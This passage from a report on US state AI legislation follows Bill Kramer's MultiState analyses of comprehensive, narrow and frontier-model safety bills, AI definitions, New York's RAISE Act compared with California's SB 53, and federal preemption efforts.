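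He supported this with counts. Most of the 150 AI bills from 2023 set up task forces or committees. By early 2024, 27 states were studying AI, and MultiState was following 70 more bills that would create study groups. Deepfakes were the most common subject of the narrow bills, with 227. Lawmakers were reacting to a fake robocall in New Hampshire's presidential primary and to fake sexual images of high school students and Taylor Swift. MultiState classed only 15 bills as comprehensive.

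According to Kramer, comprehensive bills tried to anticipate harms instead of reacting to them, and they covered the underlying AI model or system as well as its use. One of his two examples, Senator Maroney's SB 2 in Connecticut, mainly addressed algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or outcome caused by an automated system. The other, California's SB 1047, was an AI safety bill that would have placed duties on developers of the most powerful models to prevent severe harm.

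Kramer ended by writing that Congress did not look ready to act, but that comprehensive state laws on major AI models "could spark a federal response".

### What became of the comprehensive bills

The phases overlapped. States kept studying AI, and by September 2024 MultiState counted 33 that had assigned the work to a special group or a standing committee. Narrow bills also kept passing. By July 2024, 27 states had new laws on sexual deepfakes, partly because, as Kramer pointed out, legislators could easily add deepfakes to existing laws on revenge porn and child sexual abuse.

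Comprehensive bills fared worse. In January 2025, Kramer wrote that he was keeping "a keen eye" on "comprehensive consumer protection" bills, which were based on Connecticut's SB 2 and the Colorado law modeled on it. Three weeks later, in MultiState's *Virginia Moves Legislative Framework for High-Risk AI Systems* (2025), he counted 17 of them in ten states.

Virginia's HB 2094, a typical bill, would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would have needed a risk management program and an impact assessment before using such a system for a consequential decision. Developers that produced the required documents would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise, and only the attorney general could have enforced the law. The bill passed the House 51 to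 47. Kramer questioned whether Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, would sign it, and Youngkin vetoed it, as KPMG noted.

In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione's original bill would have regulated developers, deployers and sellers of AI systems. By March 2025, MultiState was reporting that his second version gave the private sector a "reprieve." The governor signed a scaled-back bill on June 22, according to Steptoe (2025). KPMG still counted the Texas law as comprehensive, but in December 2025 MultiState wrote that no other state had enacted a law like Colorado's that year.

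Connecticut's pared-down bill stalled again in 2025, but the state enacted new AI legislation in 2026, as Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* reported.

Colorado's law never took effect as first written. Legislators delayed it from February to June 30, 2026, and a working group then agreed on a replacement. Much Shelist (2026), a law firm, described the replacement as dropping risk management policies and impact assessments in favor of transparency, recordkeeping and consumer rights. It also divides fault between developers and deployers according to their share of responsibility. In July 2026, AI Law Tracker listed the law's effective date as January 1, 2027.

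In October 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum also found that lawmakers had moved away from sweeping frameworks toward narrower laws that emphasized transparency. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that governors had vetoed or derailed broader bills, including efforts to hold developers accountable for bias, and that legislators had returned with more targeted ones.

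AI safety bills did better. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act, and Illinois followed in July 2026, as Dougherty reported. These laws regulate AI model developers and try to prevent harms, so they fit Kramer's description of the comprehensive phase. He was right about what legislators would attempt. The bills that succeeded were modeled on SB 1047, while those modeled on Connecticut's SB 2 mostly were narrowed or failed.

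### Defining AI

A bill that regulates AI usually has to define it. In autumn 2023, Kramer wrote about this problem in MultiState's *What Is AI?*, the site's second update. A Rhode Island bill defined AI as any technology that can simulate human intelligence. A Michigan bill covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

Kramer argued that a broad definition can cover software that businesses used long before ChatGPT. For example, a bank's old credit-scoring formula makes predictions for an objective that people set, so it could fall under Michigan's wording. The bank might then face new duties for a tool that the bill's drafters did not have in mind.

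Some bills avoid the term "artificial intelligence." New York's proposed "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" used it only in the title and regulated "automated systems," which its introduction summarized as systems that make decisions without human intervention. That wording isn't obviously narrower than "artificial intelligence," since it could describe a thermostat, but the bill's formal definition was more detailed. Legislators found a neater solution for a New York law on sexual deepfakes. They added images "created or altered by digitization" to an existing offense, so they did not need to define AI.

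Kramer advised companies to watch these definitions so that established techniques stayed "out of the regulatory crosshairs". He did not propose a definition for states to adopt.

He returned to the subject in July 2024 with MultiState's *States Grapple with Defining AI "Developers"*. Companies often fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data, and it is unclear how much fine-tuning turns a user into a developer. Colorado's 2024 law treats anyone who "intentionally and substantially modifies" an AI system as a developer, which leaves room for argument about what is substantial.

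In November 2025, MultiState's *AI Policy Defined*, which includes Rieper's portrait, found that state definitions of AI had become more consistent. But Much Shelist was still writing about overbroad definitions in 2026.

### Regulating conduct, uses or models

In May 2024, Kramer borrowed a way of sorting AI bills from Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center. He wrote in MultiState's *Three Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that he had struggled to tell some kinds of regulation apart and found Ball's scheme helpful.

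Conduct-level regulation applies the same rules to harmful behavior whatever technology is involved. Utah's AI law, for instance, makes clear that using AI is no defense for violating consumer protection law. Use-level regulation sets rules for particular settings. The same Utah law requires certain licensed professionals to disclose when a client is dealing with generative AI, and a New Jersey bill covered hiring tools. Model-level regulation applies to the AI models themselves. SB 1047, as it stood that month, would have created a state agency to regulate large models and certify that they complied. Connecticut's SB 2 combined all three approaches.

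Ball preferred conduct-level rules and argued that any regulation of models should be federal. Kramer attributed this view to "regulatory skeptics" and did not say whether he agreed, so the update is not his own case for federal preemption. He concluded only that a growing number of state bills were regulating uses of AI.

### The RAISE Act

Kramer studied New York's RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced in March 2025, more closely than any other AI safety bill. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), the bill would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. It defined a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The final version of SB 1047 had used the same two thresholds. The RAISE Act also covered models made by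 distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

In a memo, Bores said AI labs needed to do four things: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The bill turned these into specific duties:

- **Safety plan:** Developers would publish a redacted plan, let the attorney general see the full version, and review it every year.
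- **Audits:** Outside auditors would check compliance, and developers would send annual reports to the attorney general.
- **Whistleblowers:** Employees and contractors could report serious risks without retaliation, even if the developer had broken no law.
- **Incidents:** Developers would have 72 hours to report events such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a model acting without a user's request, if these showed an increased risk of critical harm.

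Kramer added a fifth item to Bores's summary of the bill, "don't deploy unsafe models", and remarked that it "seems pretty important". This rule was already in the bill, which prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 or more casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Kramer also quoted Bores as saying the bill was meant to reduce the chance that AI "kills us all", but neither endorsed nor disputed the claim.

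Amendments removed the audits and the whistleblower protections before the legislature passed the bill in June. Bores's office believed that existing New York labor law already provided most of those protections. In MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), Kramer wrote that he expected a "tsunami" of lobbying and press coverage like the one around SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

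He also explained that the bill could still be delayed or changed after it passed. By custom, New York's legislature holds a bill until the governor asks for it, so Governor Kathy Hochul could wait until the end of the year. She could also negotiate "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce another one to change it. Hochul had done this with roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her.

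This was a good guide to what followed. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's law. She and Bores then reached a compromise, and she signed the bill on December 19, 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) compares the resulting law with SB 53. The article has no author portrait, but its author uses "I" when recalling who added the fifth item in March, which suggests Kramer wrote it.

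| | RAISE Act as introduced | As passed in June 2025 | As signed and amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Same | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as New York's final law |
| Distilled models | Covered | Covered if distillation cost at least $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |
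| Outside audits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline to report incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Ban on deploying unsafe models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

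The largest change was to the item Kramer had added. The final law requires a developer to report its assessment of a model's catastrophic risk, but drops the ban on releasing a model the developer considers too dangerous. It also broadens the definition of catastrophe by lowering the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, while keeping the $1 billion damage threshold.

New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. Its ordinary reporting deadline is much shorter, and large developers must pay for the office in the state's Department of Financial Services that oversees them. That office can write further reporting rules. The law takes effect in 2027, a year after California's.

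The January 2026 update predicted that AI safety advocates would push to add outside audits to both laws. New York had dropped the idea, but by June Law360 was reporting that a Midwestern jurisdiction was considering what could become the country's strictest AI auditing rules.

### Federal preemption

Kramer's 2024 forecast of a federal response came true, mostly as an effort to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation but dropped it from President Trump's budget bill (Goodwin, 2025). An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force began work on January 10, 2026 (The Next Web, 2026).

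The order named only one state law, Colorado's, though a leaked draft had also criticized California's SB 53. That supports Kramer's idea that comprehensive state laws would provoke the federal government. But his prediction of "a federal response" was vague, since either national rules or a ban on state rules would have fulfilled it.

Later, in March 2026, the White House called for preempting state safety and discrimination rules, and lawmakers from states with leading AI laws objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that comes closer to what Kramer had described. Goodwin (2026) explained that it would make the states' approach to frontier models national and preempt certain state laws on AI development for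 three years, while leaving much of the rest in place. Ten days after the draft's release, Levy described Congress as stalled on AI regulation.

The clearest statement on preemption linked to Kramer is in an unsigned issue of his newsletter, *Morning MultiState*, from December 16, 2025. MultiState (2025) asked whether one national standard would be preferable to states experimenting with different laws and answered "Of course", but added that no federal framework existed and that Congress might not be able to agree on one. MultiState favored a national standard in principle without endorsing the executive order or saying what a standard should require. It also defended the states' ability to correct their own mistakes, citing Colorado's delay and the consensus behind SB 53.

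The same issue predicted that the executive order would have little immediate effect because its main tools rested on "shaky legal grounds". It also suggested that states might regulate more aggressively to distance themselves from an unpopular president. The forecast was right about the overall trend, since states kept passing AI laws, but it underestimated the pressure the White House could put on individual bills.

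MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, from April 2026, reported that Tennessee lawmakers had gutted a frontier model bill after the White House intervened. Missouri's AI liability bill met resistance because the state could lose $900 million in federal broadband funding. Threats to withhold money can sway legislators before any court decides whether the threats are legal. Like most updates from 2026, this one has no author portrait, and Kramer may not have written it.

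### Talks and press quotations

There is much less evidence of what Kramer has said about AI in public. MultiState lists publications that have quoted him and groups he has spoken to, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, NCSL and the Council of State Governments, but it does not identify the articles, dates or subjects. The lists show that journalists and associations have sought him out, but not whether AI was the reason.

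Rieper may also be the source of quotations about AI from MultiState's staff. According to the biography printed with his *Supreme Court Ruling Could Impact State Age Verification Laws* (2025), Pluribus News and Stateline regularly quote him.

One interview with a known date is The Political Life's podcast episode *Meet Bill Kramer* (2024), released on December 16, 2024. It billed Kramer as MultiState's "Election Expert" and came out six weeks after the 2024 elections, so AI was probably not the main topic.

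Kramer belongs to NCSL's task force on AI, which puts him in regular contact with people who write state policy but does not show what his own views are. A July 2025 update with his portrait covers the summer meetings of lawmakers' organizations, some of which write model policies for legislators to introduce in their own states. MultiState called AI a "hot topic" at that summer's meetings but did not mention any talk by Kramer.
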